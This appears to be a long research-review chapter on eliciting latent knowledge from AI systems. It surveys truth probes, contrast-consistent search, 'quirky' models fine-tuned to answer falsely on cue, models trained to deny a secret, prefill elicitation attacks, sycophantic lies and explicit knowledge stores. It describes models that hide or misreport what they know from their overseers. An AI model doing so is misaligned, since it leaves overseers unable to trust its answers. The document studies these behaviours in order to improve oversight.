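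*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes influencing how a model generalises by training it under oversight of varying quality and telling it which quality applies. After training, the overseer asks for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. The hope is that the model already knows enough to work out what such an evaluator would conclude. But a model that took "ideal" to mean "as good as the best evaluator in training" would fit the training data equally well, so only experiments can show whether the method works.

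The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that use the agent's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, for example by rewarding answers that match a reading of the agent's activations. But the reading could go wrong in the same way as the agent. If a network represents both whether code is correct and whether the engineer would pass it, a probe trained on the engineer's labels could find either one.

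Other limits come from the mathematical setting. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so their results don't cover mismatched concepts such as phlogiston. They consider only questions about the value of a variable, not about what causes what. The theorem about predictable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. This isn't true of a real code reviewer, because people run the code it approves.

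### What would count as a belief

To judge whether a reading is right, we need a standard for what the system believes. As described earlier, Chalmers looks at what information an internal state carries and how the system uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because the usual behavioural tests don't work well on language models. For example, we can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar if the claim they choose is true, but a language model can't receive the dollar and may not value it.

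The accuracy criterion requires a reading to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. A reading can meet it by tracking something that merely coincides with truth, such as what most Westerners believe. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". None of their statements contained "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated versions of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

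Coherence requires readings to be roughly consistent with one another. A reading of "the cup is to the right of the dog" should match a reading of "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the method should also work on statements joined by "and". An overseer can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't believe both that it does and that it doesn't. However, coherence doesn't establish that a reading reports what the model takes to be true, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

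Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects, so that an overseer can test it on claims about cities and then apply it to claims nobody can check. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion for practical reasons. A model could track truth differently in every subject, but its beliefs would then be very hard to read.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher changes the model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

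A representation of "the engineer would accept this" could meet the first three criteria. It is accurate wherever the engineer can check, as coherent as the engineer's opinions, and applicable to any kind of code. Testing for use can distinguish it from a belief about whether the code works, but only with the right task. If the system's task is to answer the engineer, changing either representation could change the answer. If the system has to choose a program to fly a drone and loses points when the drone crashes, it needs information about whether the program works, not whether the engineer would approve it.

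### Searching for truth without labels

Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers, so it might also be used to find beliefs. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, using contrast-consistent search (CCS). They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and save the model's activations for both. They then subtract the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.

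A linear probe then turns the two sets of activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" texts are true. Training minimises the average, over all the questions, of:

L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, so the probe can't minimize the loss by answering 0.5 to everything. For example, if p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, then L = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, L = 0.25.

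Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change L, so CCS can sort answers into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever choice of true group gave the higher accuracy. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels.

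Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled, so this evidence comes from a single model.

A probe can also minimise L without tracking truth. Suppose half the questions, chosen at random, end with "please". The probe could set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for these questions and do the opposite for the rest. L would be zero, although the probe's answers would have nothing to do with cats or mammals. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS conditions. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe will find such a solution, because that also depends on how the activations represent the feature. But the paper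 reports that methods of this kind pick out whichever feature is most prominent, which may not be knowledge.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains where CCS goes wrong. CCS subtracts the averages to remove the most prominent difference between the paired texts, which is whether they end in "Yes" or "No". It then assumes that the next most prominent difference is whether they are true. In an assistant trained to please its users, that difference could instead be which answer the user would prefer.

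### Models that answer falsely on cue

To test whether a probe reports the truth when a model doesn't, researchers need a model that gives false answers to questions it can answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models separately on 12 datasets. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, the models trained on addition learned to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high, so they should accept 23 + 45 = 78 and reject 23 + 45 = 68. The models trained on capitals learned to pick the largest city in the region.

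Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations from Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. They measured the result as:

share recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is roughly how well Bob's answers predict the truth, and the ceiling is how well Alice's do. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap between the two. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probes had an AUC of 79%, compared with a floor of 53% and a ceiling of 87%, so they recovered about three-quarters of the gap.

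Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as it did at the best layer. An overseer can find this layer without knowing anything about Bob.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap on the hard questions when it was trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when it was trained on all the questions. The lower figure is disappointing because the main attraction of a method without labels is that it can use questions nobody can answer. CCS was also sensitive to wording. When Mallen and colleagues varied the style of the prompts for one model, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the share for the best type of labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

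Another approach detects when a model's answers have stopped following the truth, without trying to recover the truth. Mallen and colleagues recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from it. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 95%.

These experiments show that a model can keep the truth available in its activations while it outputs something else. They don't test the hardest part of ELK, because Alice is always right, so a probe that had learned "what Alice would say" would score as well as one that had learned "what is true". Some of the prompts also include the question "Does Bob think that…?", and an answer that gives Bob's mistaken opinion isn't false.

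### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One type gives hints about a secret word, and another follows an encoded instruction. Both resemble the models used to test activation oracles. A third type answers as if it knows the user's gender, but denies knowing it if asked. The researchers gave the results of various elicitation techniques to a smaller language model, which tried to guess the secret.

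The best techniques needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In another, they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. For the encoded instruction and the user's gender, these techniques led to the right guess over 90% of the time. They probably work because training taught the models to leave the secret out of their own replies, but not out of text that someone else appears to have started or written.

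Techniques that read activations also helped, but less. One was the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last and lists the words the model would output. Another used sparse autoencoders. As a control, the researchers applied the same techniques to the original models, which had no secrets. The techniques gave little or no help there, so most of the useful information must have come from the secrets.

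Almost no method recovered the secret word when the researchers asked the word-hinting models for it directly. A model can refuse to answer without activating any representation of the word, and the activations contained one in only some of the replies. Finding nothing in the activations is therefore weak evidence that a model has no secret, just as it is weak evidence that the Minetest agent knows nothing about pickaxes.

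The guesser in these experiments was told what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it had only two options. An overseer would not have that information, and any model will complete "My secret is:" with something, even if it has no secret. The overseer could try many openings and see whether the answers agree, or compare the answers with those of an earlier version of the model.

### Whether truth probes transfer

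In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that some probes trained to recognise true statements on one topic also worked on others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how much of this could be due to wording. It trains a program on the same statements but gives it only their words, without any activations. Here are two of the comparisons, with the accuracy of probes on two sizes of Llama 2:

| Trained on | Tested on | Words alone | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
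|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first row is strong evidence of transfer, because comparing numbers has little in common with translating Spanish, and the words alone were no help. In the second row, a program that has learned which numbers make "x is larger than y" true will get "x is smaller than y" wrong every time. The probe on the smaller model was almost as bad. The probe on the larger model did much better than the words alone, but its 55% accuracy is too close to guessing to be useful.

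Transfer also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements of fact, and they were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of those statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about zero, so they rated the false statements as truer than the true ones. Probes from the middle layers didn't have this problem. The early layers may encode that "Paris" goes with "France" without taking "not" into account. An overseer who followed Mallen and colleagues' rule and chose the earliest layer that worked well on simple statements could have picked one of these reversed probes.

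*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types of statement, including sycophantic ones, worked well on all of them. So the model does have a general direction for truth, but training on narrower examples doesn't find it. A Llama model with eight billion weights showed a similar pattern, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

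Transfer to sycophantic lies was much better in base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. That training seems to make the model represent sycophantic lies differently from other falsehoods. This matters for ELK because a sycophantic lie is very close to what a human simulator produces. An overseer may need labelled examples to detect such lies, and labelling them requires knowing the truth.

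### Planted and acquired knowledge

Researchers plant secrets and false answers in models so they know what a correct reading would be. If a method finds a planted secret, it can recover at least some information that a model doesn't state. But planting can make the task too easy. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two types of model without unrelated conversations. The models' activations became biased towards the secret, which made techniques that read activations look unrealistically good on the secret-word task. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had already described the secret-word model as a proof of concept and called for tests on more complex models.

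Planting a secret can also make the task too hard. Each word-hinting model learned its secret from 300 conversations, while a fact learned in ordinary training may appear in thousands of contexts and affect many more of the model's predictions. A method that misses the secret word might still find such a fact. But Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets that arise naturally over several stages of training may be spread more widely through a network and harder to find. We don't know which of these differences matters more.

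The quirky models are more realistic in one respect, because much of what they know, such as the capitals of regions, comes from ordinary training, and fine-tuning adds only Bob's mistakes. But a short round of fine-tuning may leave the model's existing knowledge intact. A model that had learned from the start to give answers its evaluators would accept might be less likely to represent the truth separately. Mallen and colleagues compared their usual fine-tuning, which changes the weights in a restricted way, with fine-tuning that could change all of them. The average share recovered fell only from 56% to 53%, so the result doesn't depend on the restricted method, but both versions started from models that already had the knowledge.

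A better test would use evaluators who know less than the model, and experts who know the truth and can check the results. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. For example, researchers could train a code-reviewing system on a large set of programs labeled by an engineer who overlooks one kind of bug. They could then train a probe on the same labels, using only programs that the engineer labeled correctly, and apply it to programs with the bugs that the engineer misses. If the probe flagged those programs, it would be reporting something that the system knows and the engineer doesn't. If it didn't flag them, the probe might have learned to predict the engineer's labels, or the system might not have detected the bugs. The researchers could distinguish these cases by asking the system to predict the programs' output.

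## How much is lost when learned knowledge is made explicit?

A probe that reliably detected what a code reviewer takes to be true would still answer only one question. Some researchers would rather convert what a network has learned into explicit statements, which an overseer can query exactly. They hope to combine the network's ability to learn with a knowledge base's ability to answer queries. Critics reply that this extracts only the knowledge that was easy to state, while the rest stays in the network and still affects its behavior.

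To measure the loss, we have to compare the explicit version's answers with the network's, not with the correct answers. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two agree. On yes-or-no questions, a network and a set of rules can each be right 90% of the time but agree only 80% of the time, if they never err on the same question. If the network still chooses the agent's actions, the explicit version only describes the network, and more training could make that description out of date.

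### Learning rules by asking questions

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied how a learner can recover hidden rules exactly by questioning a teacher. In a membership query, the learner describes one case and asks whether the rules allow it. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete set of rules. The teacher either accepts them or gives a counterexample, a case that the proposed and hidden rules treat differently.

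Suppose the hidden rules are that every pickaxe is a tool and every tool is unstackable. These are Horn rules, in which one or more conditions lead to a single conclusion. Angluin, Frazier and Pitt published an algorithm for learning such rules in 1992. A slightly simplified run goes like this:

1. The learner proposes no rules at all. The teacher's counterexample is a pickaxe that is a tool but can be stacked. The learner turns the features that this item has into conditions and the one it lacks into a conclusion: "if pickaxe and tool, then unstackable".
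2. The next counterexample is an unstackable pickaxe that isn't a tool. The two forbidden items have only "pickaxe" in common, so the learner asks whether an item could have that feature alone. The teacher answers no. The learner replaces its rule with "if pickaxe, then tool" and "if pickaxe, then unstackable".
3. The next counterexample is a stackable tool that isn't a pickaxe. It has no features in common with the item from the last query, and the teacher confirms that an item with none of the features is allowed. The learner therefore keeps its rules and adds "if tool, then pickaxe" and "if tool, then unstackable".
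4. The next counterexample is an unstackable tool that isn't a pickaxe, such as a shovel. The hidden rules allow it, so the learner deletes "if tool, then pickaxe".
5. The teacher accepts the remaining three rules. One is redundant, but together they allow exactly the same items as the hidden rules.

The learner needed five equivalence queries and two membership queries. With three features, it could have checked all eight possible items instead. But the number of items doubles with each new feature, while the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and rules.

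### A network as the teacher

We can answer membership queries about a trained network by running it on the input, but the network gives us no way to answer equivalence queries. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) found a substitute for equivalence queries that works for recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time and update their activations after each. They used it to extract finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them.

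Their method divides the network's possible activations into regions and treats each region as one state, which gives a rough automaton to compare with the learner's. If the two automata disagree about a text, the researchers run the network on it. If the network's answer differs from that of the learner's automaton, the text is a counterexample for the learner. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the method splits one of them.

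One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on its training or test examples, but the extraction method quickly found strings that the network wrongly accepted, such as "25.net". An overseer could therefore use extraction to find a flaw that ordinary testing had missed and that rules written to match the training data would have hidden.

The form of an automaton limits what it can capture. Checking whether brackets balance requires counting how deeply they are nested, and a finite automaton can count only up to a fixed depth. Researchers extracted a series of automata from a network trained on this task, and each was correct to a greater depth than the last, but none captured the general rule that covers every depth.

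Blum, Koudijs, Ozaki and Touileb (2023) applied the algorithm for Horn rules to the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They gave each model sentences about a person's occupation and when and where the person was born, with the pronoun left blank, and recorded whether the model ranked "he" or "she" higher. The extracted rules showed gender biases linked to particular occupations.

A language model's answers don't have to fit any set of Horn rules, so the researchers looked for the closest set. Suppose a model treats everything in Minetest as a tool or a block. It allows an item that is only a tool and an item that is only a block. Any Horn rules that allow both must also allow an item with only the features those two share, which is neither a tool nor a block, so the extracted rules leave out the fact that everything is one or the other. If the model has many such exceptions, the search may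 also take exponential time.

In all of this work, the network still produces the behaviour, and the extracted rules describe it using only features that the researchers chose. When random tests replace equivalence queries, the sample also limits how accurate the description can be.

### Asking a language model for everything

With GPTKB, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to write down a language model's factual knowledge without choosing the questions in advance. They started by asking GPT-4o-mini for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, written as triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They then asked about each new thing the answers mentioned, repeated this with the new answers, and merged different names for the same relation. This produced 101 million triples about more than 2.9 million things, at about a hundredth of the cost of earlier projects. A 2025 version extracted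 about 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000, which is more statements than Cyc's staff wrote in 2,000 person-years.

The statements are much less reliable than Cyc's. *Mining the Mind* (2025), a study of the GPT-4.1 version, reports that their accuracy was well below what earlier benchmarks had suggested, and that contradictions, ambiguous names and invented facts were major problems. A false statement is useful to an overseer if the model really holds it. But a model asked for facts about an obscure person may make some up on the spot, and nothing in the finished knowledge base shows which ones were made up.

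One way to check an extracted knowledge base is to repeat the extraction, as *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) did with smaller, single-topic knowledge bases. Changing the starting point or the amount of randomness in the answers had little effect on the results, but changing the language of the questions had a larger one. A fact that appears only when the questions are in English depends on the prompt as well as the model.

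Extraction can also make it possible to answer questions that the model can't. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son would supply the triple (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer). A program can search the triples from either end, so it can find Pfeiffer's son. The knowledge base is therefore a good guide to what follows from the model's stored knowledge, but not to what the model will say about Pfeiffer. The model itself never uses the triples, and they can't express much of what it learned, such as how likely something is or under what conditions it holds.

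### Repairing the answers

A program can store a model's answers and repair contradictions among them. BeliefBank, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores a language model's yes-or-no answers, each weighted by the model's confidence. A constraint solver then changes answers to fit a set of rules, overriding as little total weight as possible.

Suppose a model answers yes to "Is a penguin a bird?" with weight 0.9 and yes to "Is a penguin a mammal?" with weight 0.5. One rule is that no bird is a mammal. The solver rejects the weaker answer, for a penalty of 0.5, which makes the store consistent and correct.

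Now suppose the model also answers yes to "Do penguins produce milk?" with weight 0.6, and another rule is that whatever produces milk is a mammal. Keeping "bird" means giving up two answers with a total weight of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. "Bird" has a weight of only 0.9, so the solver gives it up instead. The store is consistent again, but the solver has rejected a correct answer and kept two wrong ones that each had a lower weight.

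In tests on simple facts about plants and animals, BeliefBank made answers more consistent and more accurate. It also worked better when the program gave the model relevant stored answers before asking the next question. The researchers supplied the rules, so some of the improvement came from knowledge the model may not have had.

REFLEX, a 2023 successor, gets the reasons from the model too. It prompts the model for statements that would support each possible answer, then for statements that would support those, and builds a network of claims for the solver to reconcile. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, while accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that much of BeliefBank's gain in accuracy may have depended on good rules from outside, though the two systems used different models and questions.

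Neither system is designed to represent the original model faithfully. If the model classifies penguins as mammals and the solver corrects this, an overseer who reads the store will not learn of the mistake. That's fine if every answer and action comes from the store, because the store is then part of the agent. But if the model also acts without consulting the store, the corrected entries are misleading, and an overseer would want to keep the original answers as well.

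### Controlling what enters the store

A language model can still make things up when its output goes to a reasoning program. It can give the program a false premise, from which the program derives a false conclusion by valid steps. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restricts what the model may write. The model reads a source, such as a contract, and proposes facts and rules. A checker looks for support for them in the source, and a separate program derives the answer and keeps the proof.

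The most useful restriction limits the model's vocabulary, so that it may not state as a fact anything that is the conclusion of some rule. Given the rules about pickaxes, it could write that an item is a pickaxe, but not that it is a tool or unstackable. Those statements can enter the store only by being derived from the rules. In the main experiments, this restriction was only an instruction in the prompt. The researchers later tested an enforced version by replaying recorded proposals with forbidden conclusions added.

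They tried the system on 240 legal questions that take two to four steps. In some, a middle link is missing, so the conclusion doesn't follow even though it looks as if it should. The table counts a refusal to answer as a mistake:

| Method | All questions | Questions with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasoning in writing | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Model given the relevant rules | 87.9% | 75.8% |
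| Logic-LM, an earlier system that translates questions into logic | 83.3% | 68.3% |
| Model plus reasoning program | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| The same, with restricted writing and two readings that must agree | 97.1% | 98.3% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the reasoning program. The extra controls didn't significantly change overall accuracy, but they changed the type of failure. The full system answered 233 of the 240 questions correctly and refused to answer the other seven.

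The loss of correct answers from checking is clearer on a public set of questions about what contracts imply. Li and colleagues took pairs of readings that already agreed and compared results with and without a further check against the contract. With DeepSeek as the language model, the check blocked 63 of the 252 remaining wrong answers, but also 51 correct ones. With another model, Seed, it blocked 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. The checker can be the same model that made the first reading, so it may misread a clause the same way twice.

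A test on medical calculations lets us estimate how much the explicit route leaves out. With Seed, the system answered 78% of the questions, and 92.9% of those answers were correct. When it sent the remaining 22% to the same model without the checks, instead of leaving them unanswered, overall accuracy rose from 72.5% to 90.1%, so the unchecked model must have answered about 80% of them correctly (17.6/22). The figures for DeepSeek imply almost the same share. In this test, the model could correctly answer most of the questions that the store couldn't support.

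The answer depends on statements that an overseer can read when the system answers through the store, but not when it falls back on the model. The premises also come from documents supplied with the question, not from what the model learned in training. The results show how to control a model's reading of a contract, but they don't show that anyone can move the model's own knowledge into a store without loss.

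### Agents trained to answer questions

An alternative is to train an agent to answer queries from the start. *Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) does this for agents that navigate small grids with obstacles. The network takes in a state and a question, such as which squares the agent can reach within a given number of moves, how far away a square is, or which of two goals is better. Each type of question has its own output module, and choosing a move is one more type of question.

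He scored the answers about reachable squares by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of squares in both the predicted and the true set divided by the number in either. If ten squares are reachable and the network names nine of them plus one that isn't, the score is 9/11, or 0.82. Here are the results for three ways of training:

| Trained on | Reachable squares (IoU) | Average error in distance | Comparisons answered correctly | Return from acting |
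|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 0.72 | 8.4 | 74% | 0.89 |
| Questions only | 0.99 | 1.2 | 92% | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 2.1 | 88% | 0.82 |

Zakershahrak concludes that knowing the world and acting well need fundamentally different representations. The middle row is weak evidence for this, because we would expect a network that never trained on rewards to act badly. The last row suggests that one network can do both fairly well, with a modest loss in each. The trained network also answered 73% of combined questions it had never seen, such as which squares are reachable from both of two places, compared with 41% for a network without the separate modules.

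For an overseer, the main problem is the way the answers are scored. During training, the program works out the correct answer from the rules of the grid and rewards the network for matching it. A perfect score shows that the question module has learned the grid, but not that the agent uses the same information to choose its moves. If the part that chooses moves had wrongly learned to treat an open corridor as blocked, the question module could still correctly report that the corridor is open, which would mislead the overseer about what the agent is acting on.

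The training penalises some contradictions between answers, such as reporting that a square is reachable in five moves and also that it is eight moves away. Comparing answers with actions in a similar way would test fidelity. Researchers could look for cases where the agent heads for a square it has just reported as unreachable, or takes a long detour around a corridor it has reported as open.

### Scientist AI

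In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and others propose a more ambitious system, a "Scientist AI" that would only answer queries. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, written as logical statements in ordinary or formal language. An inference machine, which is a neural network, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. *The Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example of estimating the probability that "this apple falls onto me" while considering hypotheses such as "the apple is still green".

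The right answer to a query is an average over all the theories, weighted by how well each fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but the second is ten bits longer, so its weight is 1,024 times smaller. If the first gives a 1% chance that a drug will harm a patient and the second gives 90%, the weighted average is about 1.1%. As with ASK in a knowledge base, the stored theories determine a single correct answer, but here the answer is a probability.

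Under the plan, if someone writes on a web page that AI will never surpass humans, the system records as fact only that they wrote it. Whether the claim is true becomes a separate, unobserved variable that may help explain why they wrote it. An overseer can then ask whether the claim is true instead of asking what people would write about it.

The plan's supporters have a good argument that the explicit part could be small. The rules of Go fit on about a page, but playing well takes a large network. The laws of physics are also short, but working out how molecules behave takes enormous computation. A system that stored its theory of the world explicitly and used a network only to work out the consequences would keep the knowledge itself readable.

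Critics can use the same example, because a page of rules leaves out nearly everything that makes the best Go program worth questioning, such as which of two positions is stronger and why. The rules entail the answer, but nobody can compute it from them directly, so we have to trust the network's estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts much of this. It compares the inference machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a real stream by an intuition they can't put into words. It acknowledges that the intuitive answer will often be more precise and will generally remain uninterpretable, although users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations.

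*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. The network can answer directly, or it can first generate relevant statements, estimate how likely each is to be true, and combine the results, so that the stated reasons contribute to the answer. Training also penalises inconsistent probabilities, so it should penalise a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion.

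This makes the explanations more than a commentary, but they may still be incomplete. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs that no statement in its language expresses, and that their design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge. The design also depends on "X is true" having its intended meaning in the network even where nobody can check. Friedl and colleagues' theorems on honesty are a reason not to assume this.

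The 2026 paper's main theorem tries to do without a complete reading of the network. It concerns predictors that would cause some specified harm even when a guardrail blocks answers with a high estimated risk. To get past the guardrail, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many queries. The theorem states:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

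R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes dangerous predictors at most 100 times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because few possible predictors would make such a coordinated pattern of errors, and that C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They haven't measured either number for a real system.

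Scientist AI is still mainly a design. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but no finished method. According to the 2025 plan, researchers had tried the proposed way of generating theories only on narrow subjects with short theories. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, which it called essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. Until such tests measure how often the stated reasons account for the network's answers, we can't tell how much knowledge this design would lose.

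### Storing more than words

Less might be lost if the explicit store weren't limited to words. In 2021, Eric Drexler proposed storing knowledge in what he called quasilinguistic neural representations. The knowledge would form a graph, much like the parts of a sentence and the links between them, but each point would hold an embedding, a list of numbers that a network has learned, instead of a word. The entry for a pickaxe could be linked to entries for "tool" and "stone", while its embedding recorded details of shape and wear that would be tedious or impossible to describe.

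Drexler expects AI systems to adopt such stores because they are useful. A system could look up facts by similarity instead of holding them all in its weights, add a new fact after seeing it once, and compare entries to find mistakes. Many agents could share one store, so correcting an entry would correct it for all of them. He also thinks training would tend to give separate meanings to separate parts of the graph. He suggests that, at worst, people could tell what an entry is about but not most of what it records.

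The extra detail in embeddings makes exact queries harder. In a knowledge base, two symbols either match or they don't, and every step of a proof relies on this. Two embeddings match to some degree, so "Is a pickaxe a tool?" might get the answer 0.8, and there is no agreed standard for judging whether a chain of such steps is correct. One reader asked Drexler for a short mathematical definition because they couldn't see how his proposal generalised formal logic.

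The comments on Drexler's proposal also include a broader objection. Suppose an unrestricted network learns to do something impressive using representations that nobody understands. If we then force it to store its knowledge in simple, readable graphs and it performs just as well, the complicated processing has probably moved into the parts we didn't restrict. More powerful training will be more effective at moving it there. On this view, the graphs could still help people understand an agent in outline, but they couldn't support detailed guarantees.

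Drexler replied that this treats AI as one agent with one search process behind it. He expects many specialised systems, each with only the resources its task needs, drawing on a large shared body of knowledge. Opaque networks would supply skills such as driving or conversation and would complement the shared knowledge instead of replacing it. Limiting an agent's size would leave it less room for hidden knowledge, but he accepts that the agents would keep some knowledge of their own and doesn't establish how much.

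Researchers could help measure this loss by deleting the entry "tools don't stack" from a shared store and watching an agent that had seemed to rely on it. If the agent starts trying to stack its pickaxes, it was using the entry. If its behavior doesn't change, it has the same knowledge somewhere else, and an overseer who queries the store is not querying the knowledge the agent acts on.
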